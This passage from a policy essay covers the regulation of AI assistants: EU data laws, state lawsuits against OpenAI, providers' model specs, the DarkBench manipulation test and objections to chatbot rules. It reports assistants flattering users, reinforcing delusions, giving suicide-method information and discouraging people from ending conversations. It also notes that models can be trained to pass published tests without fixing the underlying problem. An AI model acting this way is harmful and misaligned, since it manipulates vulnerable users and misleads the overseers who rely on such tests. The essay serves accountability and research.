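European data-protection law gives people the right to receive the personal data they have provided to a company in a form that other software can read, and national authorities enforce this right. It covers a user's messages to an assistant, but regulators interpret it as excluding conclusions the company has drawn about her. For example, the company may not have to hand over an assistant's inference that she is anxious about money. A company must send the data directly to a rival only where this is technically feasible, so it has little reason to make such transfers feasible.

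The EU's Digital Markets Act is stronger because it requires the largest platforms, known as gatekeepers, to give users continuous, real-time access to their own data. The Act can cover virtual assistants, but the European Commission has to designate each company and service. It designated Google, Microsoft and Meta for products such as search, Windows and social networks, so users of their chatbots benefit only if the Commission designates the chatbot or treats it as part of a covered product.

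A third law, the Data Act, requires cloud companies to help customers switch providers, and bans switching charges from January 12, 2027. It is less clear whether a subscription to an assistant counts as a cloud service. Neither the three laws nor the memory import tools that providers already offer can transfer a user's habits or attachments.

### Lawsuits

Families and states have also gone to court. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave their son information about the suicide method he used. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI now faces dozens of private lawsuits. Florida sued it in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14, all but one with Republican attorneys general.

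Eight states have sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, seeking financial penalties and changes to its safety practices, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. Under such laws, a state can often win by showing that a company misled the public about safety, without proving that a chatbot caused a particular death.

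OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young people, including parental controls and break reminders. It launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and all the incidents in the lawsuits may predate it, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. Common Sense Media, an advocacy group, says some of the new protections don't work as intended.

Such claims can be expensive, as social media cases show. In August 2026 Meta settled with a large group of states that accused it of deliberately designing features to addict children. It agreed to pay up to $18 billion, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media*, or up to $17.1 billion, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*. At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI would need at least five months to bring in that much revenue.

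The Meta case and the claims about ChatGPT's agreeableness both concern product design. But a settlement sets no legal precedent, and courts have barely considered whether a chatbot's words are protected speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that the chatbot's words were protected.

Lawsuits are slow and mainly punish severe harm. The states' case against Meta took about three years. If an assistant talks a woman out of apologising to her sister, she has no case worth bringing.

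### What companies have promised

Providers also write rules for their own assistants. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, tells them not to flatter users or agree with them by default. It also says they should support a user's relationships with other people, not encourage isolation or emotional reliance, and not treat selling more OpenAI products as a goal in itself.

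Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, asks Claude to avoid sycophancy and not to encourage engagement or reliance that does not serve the person. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. The constitution also asks Claude not to favour Anthropic in its advice, a rule that addresses the industry's interest in what people believe about AI.

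These documents govern the assistant's replies, but the pressures described earlier affect the staff who choose which version to release. OpenAI's guidelines already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the flattering GPT-4o update. OpenAI has separately promised not to optimise for time spent. That promise applies to staff decisions, but outsiders can't see the tests those decisions depend on.

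Outsiders can check whether companies follow some of the rules, for example by presenting an assistant with both sides of a dispute. But only the provider can see how its assistant treats someone after months of daily conversation, or what the assistant's training rewarded.

No regulator enforces these documents directly, but a company that broke a public promise could face a deception claim, as in the FTC's proposal on ideological bias. That risk gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to promise less.

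### Tests and disclosure

A public test can make flattery easier to detect, which raises *p* in the formula above. *DarkBench* (Kran and colleagues, 2025) used 660 prompts to test 14 models for six kinds of manipulative design, including flattery, favouring the provider's own products and encouraging a false sense of friendship. AI judges found manipulation in 48% of replies on average across the six categories. Flattery was the rarest kind, at 13%.

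A test that uses a single reply to each prompt can't measure dependence, which takes weeks to develop. The month-long trials by Kirk, Fang and their colleagues measured it, but a provider may release a new model before such a trial ends. Providers can also train a model to pass a published test without fixing the problem elsewhere.

Providers disclose little about what they optimise. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would have been about 1.2 million people at the time. But the company does not publish its data on how often users return or how much they trust ChatGPT.

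By January 2029, an independent auditor must examine how each chatbot provider that allows child users complies with California's law. The auditor will have access to the documents reasonably needed for the audit. The public will see only a high-level summary, but the attorney general can obtain the full report for cause. An auditor could find out whether a company had a working rule against flattery, but the law doesn't require providers to publish the measures they used to choose which version to release.

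### Objections to these rules

One objection to regulating chatbots is that it is paternalistic. Some people prefer a flattering chatbot even after trying the alternatives, and a law that took it away would override that choice. The objection is weaker for children, for adults whose choices in the moment differ from what they would want on reflection, and for rules that leave people a choice, such as a right to take their data elsewhere.

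Free speech is a harder problem, at least in the United States. *NY Bars AI Chatbots From Using Emotional Tactics With Kids* (Atkins, 2026) reports that business groups call New York's law unconstitutionally vague and too broad. The law's ban on chatbots giving minors "personal opinions" looks especially open to challenge, because it regulates what an assistant may express. Limits on notifications or session length would probably be easier to defend. A vague rule also lets officials choose which answers to punish, and governments have already used their power over AI companies to influence what assistants express.

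Rules for minors also affect adults' privacy. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that such rules push companies to collect identity documents or face scans from everyone, according to Straight Arrow News' *The privacy paradox*. The group would prefer the same privacy protections for all users. California allows something close to this by letting a provider skip age checks if it applies the children's protections to everyone. New York requires a provider to check a user's age before offering features banned for minors, so an adult who refuses the check may get the children's version.

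Some rules could also reduce free access. OpenAI's ads bring in little per free user today, so limiting them would not yet affect most people's access, but a limit would matter more if advertising grew as OpenAI hopes. Teenagers could lose access sooner. Most of California's duties apply only to companies that allow children to use their chatbots, so a company could avoid them by shutting children out. Geo News' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026) reports that Tech:NYC, an industry group, warned after New York's law passed that keeping children safe should not cut them off from tools for learning.

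Large companies can absorb compliance costs that small ones cannot. An association of start-ups made this argument against California's bill, according to the California State Assembly's *SB 1119*. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that OpenAI publicly supported the bill on the day the governor signed it. OpenAI may want rules that stop its rivals from gaining by flattering children, or it may support the bill because it can afford to comply more easily than smaller companies can.

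California exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from audits until 2032. The exemption protects start-ups, but it probably also covers many of the companion apps whose chatbots tried to stop people from ending conversations.
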